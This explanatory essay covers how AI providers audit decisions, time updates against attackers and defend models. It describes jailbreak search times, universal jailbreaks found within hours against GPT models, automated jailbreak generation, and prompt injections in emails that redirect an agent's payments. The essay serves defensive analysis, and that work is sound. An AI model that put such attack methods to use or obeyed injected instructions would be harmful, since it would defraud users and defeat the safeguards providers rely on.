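Randomised decisions are harder to audit. Suppose a lender tosses a coin to choose between two rules, and an applicant satisfies only one of them. If the lender rejects the application, an auditor who reruns it will see it approved half the time. The rerun doesn't show whether the original decision was correct, or which rule the lender used.

Discrimination is also harder to prove when a system's decisions are partly random. An auditor can test a fixed rule by submitting two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, because a different result shows unequal treatment. If the rule is random, the results may differ by chance, so the auditor needs many more applications. For example, if the system approves 50% of men's applications and 45% of otherwise identical ones from women, the auditor needs about 1,570 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting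 the gap at the 5% significance level. Randomness makes robustness harder to test in a similar way.

The lender can let an auditor replay a decision by storing the application, the model version and the random seed. The seed is the starting number from which a computer usually calculates its "random" numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Large neural networks may need extra care, because small rounding differences between computers can sometimes change the result. The lender must also keep future seeds secret, or attackers could predict the random numbers.

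A log doesn't by itself prove that the lender chose the seed fairly. A dishonest lender could try several seeds and keep one that rejects the applicant. To prevent this, the lender can publish a hash of the seed before applications arrive. An auditor can later check that the seed matches the hash.

Even a perfect record may not satisfy the applicant. It can show that a random draw caused the rejection, but the applicant can't correct a random draw as they could a wrong income figure. If the lender allows another try with a fresh draw, people who know to reapply gain an advantage over those who don't. The lender could have a person review rejected applications under both rules. It could also use randomness only to choose which applications get extra fraud checks, and apply a fixed rule to the loan itself.

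The problem is simpler when a system changes without being random. The lender has to keep the version that made each decision, which means about 260 versions if updates are weekly and the period for complaints is five years.

### Limiting the damage from updates

Staged release limits the number of people a bad update can harm. Suppose a provider handles ten million legitimate messages a day, and a new filter wrongly blocks one in 1,000. Releasing it to everyone would block 10,000 legitimate messages a day, while a trial on 1% of the mail would block about 100. That should be enough for someone to notice, provided the recipients can see and report blocked messages. OpenAI's A/B test also exposed only a few users at first, but this did not help because the company was measuring the wrong thing. A drawback of staged release is that it leaves most users on the old version longer, even when attackers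 are already exploiting it.

Once someone has noticed a harmful update, rolling it back shortens the time it does harm. The provider has to keep the old version, and any software that depends on it, ready to run. OpenAI's experience suggests also preparing a smaller, faster correction, since the change to the system prompt took effect before the full rollback. But rolling back a security update restores the weakness it fixed, so the provider may have to choose between a filter that blocks honest customers and one that spammers know how to beat.

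A provider can avoid some of these problems by leaving the main model unchanged and updating only a guard classifier. An update may cause the guard to block legitimate requests or allow harmful ones, but it can't make the main model flatter people or become worse at arithmetic. Engineers have less to retest, and the provider can keep many old versions of a small guard beside one copy of the large model.

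The guard can still seriously disrupt ordinary use. PIGuard, for example, nearly halved the share of legitimate tasks that one agent completed. Engineers therefore need to test the guard and the main model together after each update. The main model also keeps its weaknesses, so an attacker who gets past the guard can keep using the same jailbreaks on the main model.

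## When is it worth changing a system, and how often?

Every update costs money and may introduce mistakes, so a provider has to decide how often to make one. Security researchers have studied a similar decision about passwords and encryption keys, which organisations replace at intervals in case someone has secretly stolen them.

### A game of secret takeovers

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this decision as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for a resource, such as a password. Either can take control at any moment by accepting a fixed penalty, and neither sees the other move. Each player's score is the share of time they hold the resource, minus their average penalty over time.

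Suppose a company resets a password every ten days, and stealing it costs an attacker as much as six days of access is worth. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule will steal the password at a random point between resets and get five days of access on average, which loses money. An attacker who knows the schedule can profit by stealing each new password right after the reset, which gives ten days of access. The company then has almost no time in sole control. If it reset the password every five days, even perfectly timed thefts would lose money, and a rational attacker would give up.

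Van Dijk and colleagues compared regular schedules with schedules that draw each interval at random. When neither player learns anything about the other's timing, a regular schedule with a random starting point does best for a given number of moves. Against an attacker who finds out when the last reset happened, a regular schedule fails unless it is fast enough to drive the attacker out. The defender can instead make a reset equally likely at every moment, so that knowing the time of the last one doesn't help the attacker predict the next.

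When resets are timed purely at random, some are wasted because they come soon after the previous one. In simulations where the attacker's moves cost twice as much as the defender's, the defender scored 0.50 with purely random timing and 0.72 with a fixed wait added after each move.

In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues applied the game to real systems and recommended resetting passwords at random intervals instead of the usual 90 days. They also advised defenders to make their own moves easier and the attacker's harder. For example, restoring a virtual machine from a clean copy takes a couple of minutes, and splitting a key between several servers forces an attacker to break into all of them. For a language model, updating only the guard classifier is a similarly easy move.

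A password reset always locks the thief out, but a retrained model may still have the old weakness. FlipIt also lets the attacker take over immediately, whereas finding an attack on a model takes time. Tulane University's *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time* adapts FlipIt so that the attacker must first search for a random length of time.

### How long the provider is exposed

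A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how search time and surviving attacks affect the result. Suppose a provider updates its system every P days. Attackers notice each update at once, take T days to find a new attack, and use it until the next update. If P is greater than T, they have a working attack for this share of the time:

(P − T) / P

With T = 3, monthly updates leave the system exposed 90% of the time and weekly updates 57%. If a share s of old attacks survives each update, the exposure is

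s + (1 − s) × (P − T) / P

With s = 0.5, weekly updates leave the system exposed 79% of the time. The table also shows what happens if automated attackers cut the search to three hours:

| Updates | Three-day search, no attacks survive | Three-day search, half survive | Three-hour search, no attacks survive | Three-hour search, half survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 90% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
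| Weekly | 57% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Daily | 0% | 50% | 88% | 94% |

If no attacks survive, only the ratio of P to T matters. A provider that updates weekly when the search takes three days would have to update every seven hours to stay at 57% if the search took three hours.

Updating a system more often can't reduce the risk from attacks that survive the updates. That risk can be high, since most of the CIFAR-10 attacks that beat one Morphence pool also beat later ones. An attacker can also keep several attacks in reserve. If each of five attacks has an independent 50% chance of surviving an update, there is a 97% chance that at least one will.

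The estimate of zero exposure with daily updates is too low, because some searches finish within a day. If a search takes three days on average but is equally likely to succeed at any moment, daily updates leave the system exposed about 15% of the time.

In this model, replacing a fixed seven-day schedule with purely random intervals averaging seven days raises exposure to an attacker with a three-day search from 57% to 65%, because the attacker gains more time from the long gaps than they lose from the short ones. Random timing is more useful when the attacker has to commit money or effort without knowing how long the attack will last. For example, someone preparing a large mailing couldn't be sure that no update would come that day.

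### How long attacks take now

Safeguards on the best-protected language models have become much harder to beat. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours.

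Several hours is still short compared with the time between most updates. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in its test of GPT-5.5. If attackers worked at that speed, a provider whose daily updates removed every old attack would still be exposed 75% of the time.

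GPT-5.6 went through several rounds of attack and repair before its release in 2026. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches, which would cost about $1.4 million at the $2 per hour assumed earlier. The best jailbreak from those searches succeeded 10% of the time before OpenAI's fixes and 0% afterward.

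The AI Security Institute's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and its exact policy wording, and they saw the classifiers' verdicts in real time. Ordinary attackers lack this help and would probably need longer, although automation is reducing the work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's team using an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to one system until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. In February 2026 the institute also announced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

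The search time T varies widely even for one model, because developers protect some subjects more than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker describes needing about ten minutes for less protected requests, and between 30 minutes and five hours for the latest models from different companies. Once someone publishes a working attack, T falls to nearly zero for everyone else.

### When does an update pay for itself?

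The cost of updating can go into the same model. Let c be the cost of one update, measured in days of exposure. If a working attack costs the provider $10,000 a day and an update costs $6,000 in testing and mistakes, c is 0.6. The total loss per day, as a share of what constant exposure would cost, is

s + (1 − s) × (P − T) / P + c / P = 1 − ((1 − s) × T − c) / P

Never updating gives a loss of 1, so updating is worthwhile only if

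c < (1 − s) × T

With T = 3 and s = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5 days, so an update that costs 0.6 days is worth making. The best interval is P = T, or three days. Surviving attacks would then cost the provider $5,000 a day and updates another $2,000, compared with $10,000 a day for doing nothing. If the search takes three hours, the right-hand side is at most 0.125 days, and no schedule pays for itself. The provider would need much cheaper updates or a way to slow the attackers.

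The exact interval is only a rough guide, since real search times vary. But the inequality favours change when searches are slow, few attacks survive, and c is low. An update that blocks a lot of legitimate mail has a high c even if the engineering is free. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one way to keep s low, which is to retest every jailbreak from earlier rounds before releasing a new model.

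As in FlipIt, updates can also deter an attacker whose search is expensive, even if they come too late to stop the attacker from finding an attack. Suppose an attack takes three days and $2,000 to find, then earns $1,000 a day. If the system is updated every five days, the attacker has two days to use the attack and only breaks even. With updates every four days, the attacker has one day and loses $1,000. This wouldn't deter someone who attacks for political reasons or needs only one success.

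A provider that detects attacks quickly doesn't need to know T or update on a fixed schedule. If it updates R days after each new attack appears, and no old attacks still work after the update, the system is exposed for R / (T + R) of the time. In the earlier spam example, the total response time was 80 hours, so with a three-day search the system would be exposed 53% of the time. Cutting detection from 72 hours to eight would reduce this to 18%. The provider also doesn't have to update when nobody is attacking.

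### Making the attack pointless

It is sometimes cheaper to change the process around a model than the model itself. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies should consider this before trying to build a robust model. Adversarial training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and it may also reduce accuracy.

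Their simplest calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model is at least as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, and that all errors are equally bad. The robust model is then worth using only if it loses less than A × p in accuracy, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. If A is 95% and p is 1%, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

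That conclusion depends heavily on the cost of an attack. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, then by the same equation, the robust model's accuracy can fall to about 86%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a lender can recover a mistaken loan but not one sent to a criminal abroad.

They judge white-box attacks impractical against most companies, because an attacker with that much access usually has easier options. For example, an intruder who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could alter the written record instead. This argument is less convincing when the model is public, as Magika was. They also call poisoning unrealistic for a typical company, which may be too optimistic given the later finding that 250 documents can plant a trigger in a language model.

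In one of their cases, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face-recognition check, and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. A better model might have caught those particular fakes, but Raff and colleagues suggest changing the process so that people register in person and receive a cryptographic key for signing invoices. A convincing fake face would then no longer be enough.

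They also suggest retraining every quarter so that attacks expire, though they call this slow. In the timing model, a system retrained quarterly is exposed 97% of the time to an attacker who needs three days to find an attack. Quarterly retraining would help mainly against attacks that take months to prepare.

### Limits, identity checks and people

Query limits make T longer. An attack that needs 1,000 queries takes ten days at 100 queries a day, so a weekly update would interrupt it. An attacker with ten accounts could finish in a day, so limits work better alongside identity checks that make extra accounts hard to get. Neither measure does much to slow efficient attacks, such as the automated search that often hijacked an agent within a few dozen queries. The provider can also slow an attack by giving less feedback, such as by returning only "match" or "no match" from a face-recognition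 system.

Identity checks also let a provider give people different levels of access. OpenAI offers verified security researchers help that it blocks for other users, and it can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a specialised model for authorised security work that refuses fewer risky requests. The general model can then refuse more of them without cutting off everyone with a legitimate need. But honest people who haven't been verified lose that help too, and a criminal may steal a verified account.

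People can approve an action before it happens or check a sample of decisions afterwards. Raff and colleagues recommend random audits, partly because they show how common attacks are. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no attacks, the provider can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.3% of all decisions, provided the reviewers would recognise an attack. Reviewing every decision would give more protection. This is impractical for a spam filter that handles ten million messages a day, but makes more sense for rare and costly actions, such as large payments.

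### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, defends AI agents against prompt injection by dividing the work between two language models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to read a supplier's latest email and pay the invoice. The first model, the planner, sees only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. A second model reads the email and extracts the details but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

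If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, the instruction never reaches the planner, and the program has no step for forwarding files. The attacker can still change the data, for example by putting their own account number in the email. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks those labels against a written policy before using a tool. The policy might allow payments only to account numbers from the user's address book. The interpreter would then block a payment to the attacker's account.

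*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure than Spotlighting or prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo, with a fairly small drop in completed tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that it is significantly slower than lightweight filters. A company can add CaMeL without retraining its model, but someone has to write the policies. If the payment policy ignores the amount, an attacker who has a real account with the user can still change $100 to $900.

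### Aren't these fixed designs too?

A fixed design isn't necessarily weak. AES has stayed the same since 2001 without becoming easy to break. An attacker can study CaMeL's rules for as long as they like, as they can a static classifier, but the classifier is vulnerable because it makes mistakes that nobody can list in advance. A rule that forbids payments to unlisted accounts applies however the attacker words the email, and knowing the rule doesn't help them get round it.

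The guarantee covers only what the rules cover, and it holds only if the software enforces them correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. The planner may also write a bad program. When engineers find such a flaw, they have to update the system, but they can often close it with an exact rule and test that the rule works, which gives them an assurance that retraining a classifier does not.

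This kind of protection doesn't work for many tasks. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't stop a user from jailbreaking the model. A spam filter has to base its decision on untrusted text, because its job is to judge that text. An assistant could use CaMeL to control payments and still need a frequently updated filter to keep fraudulent invoices out of the inbox.
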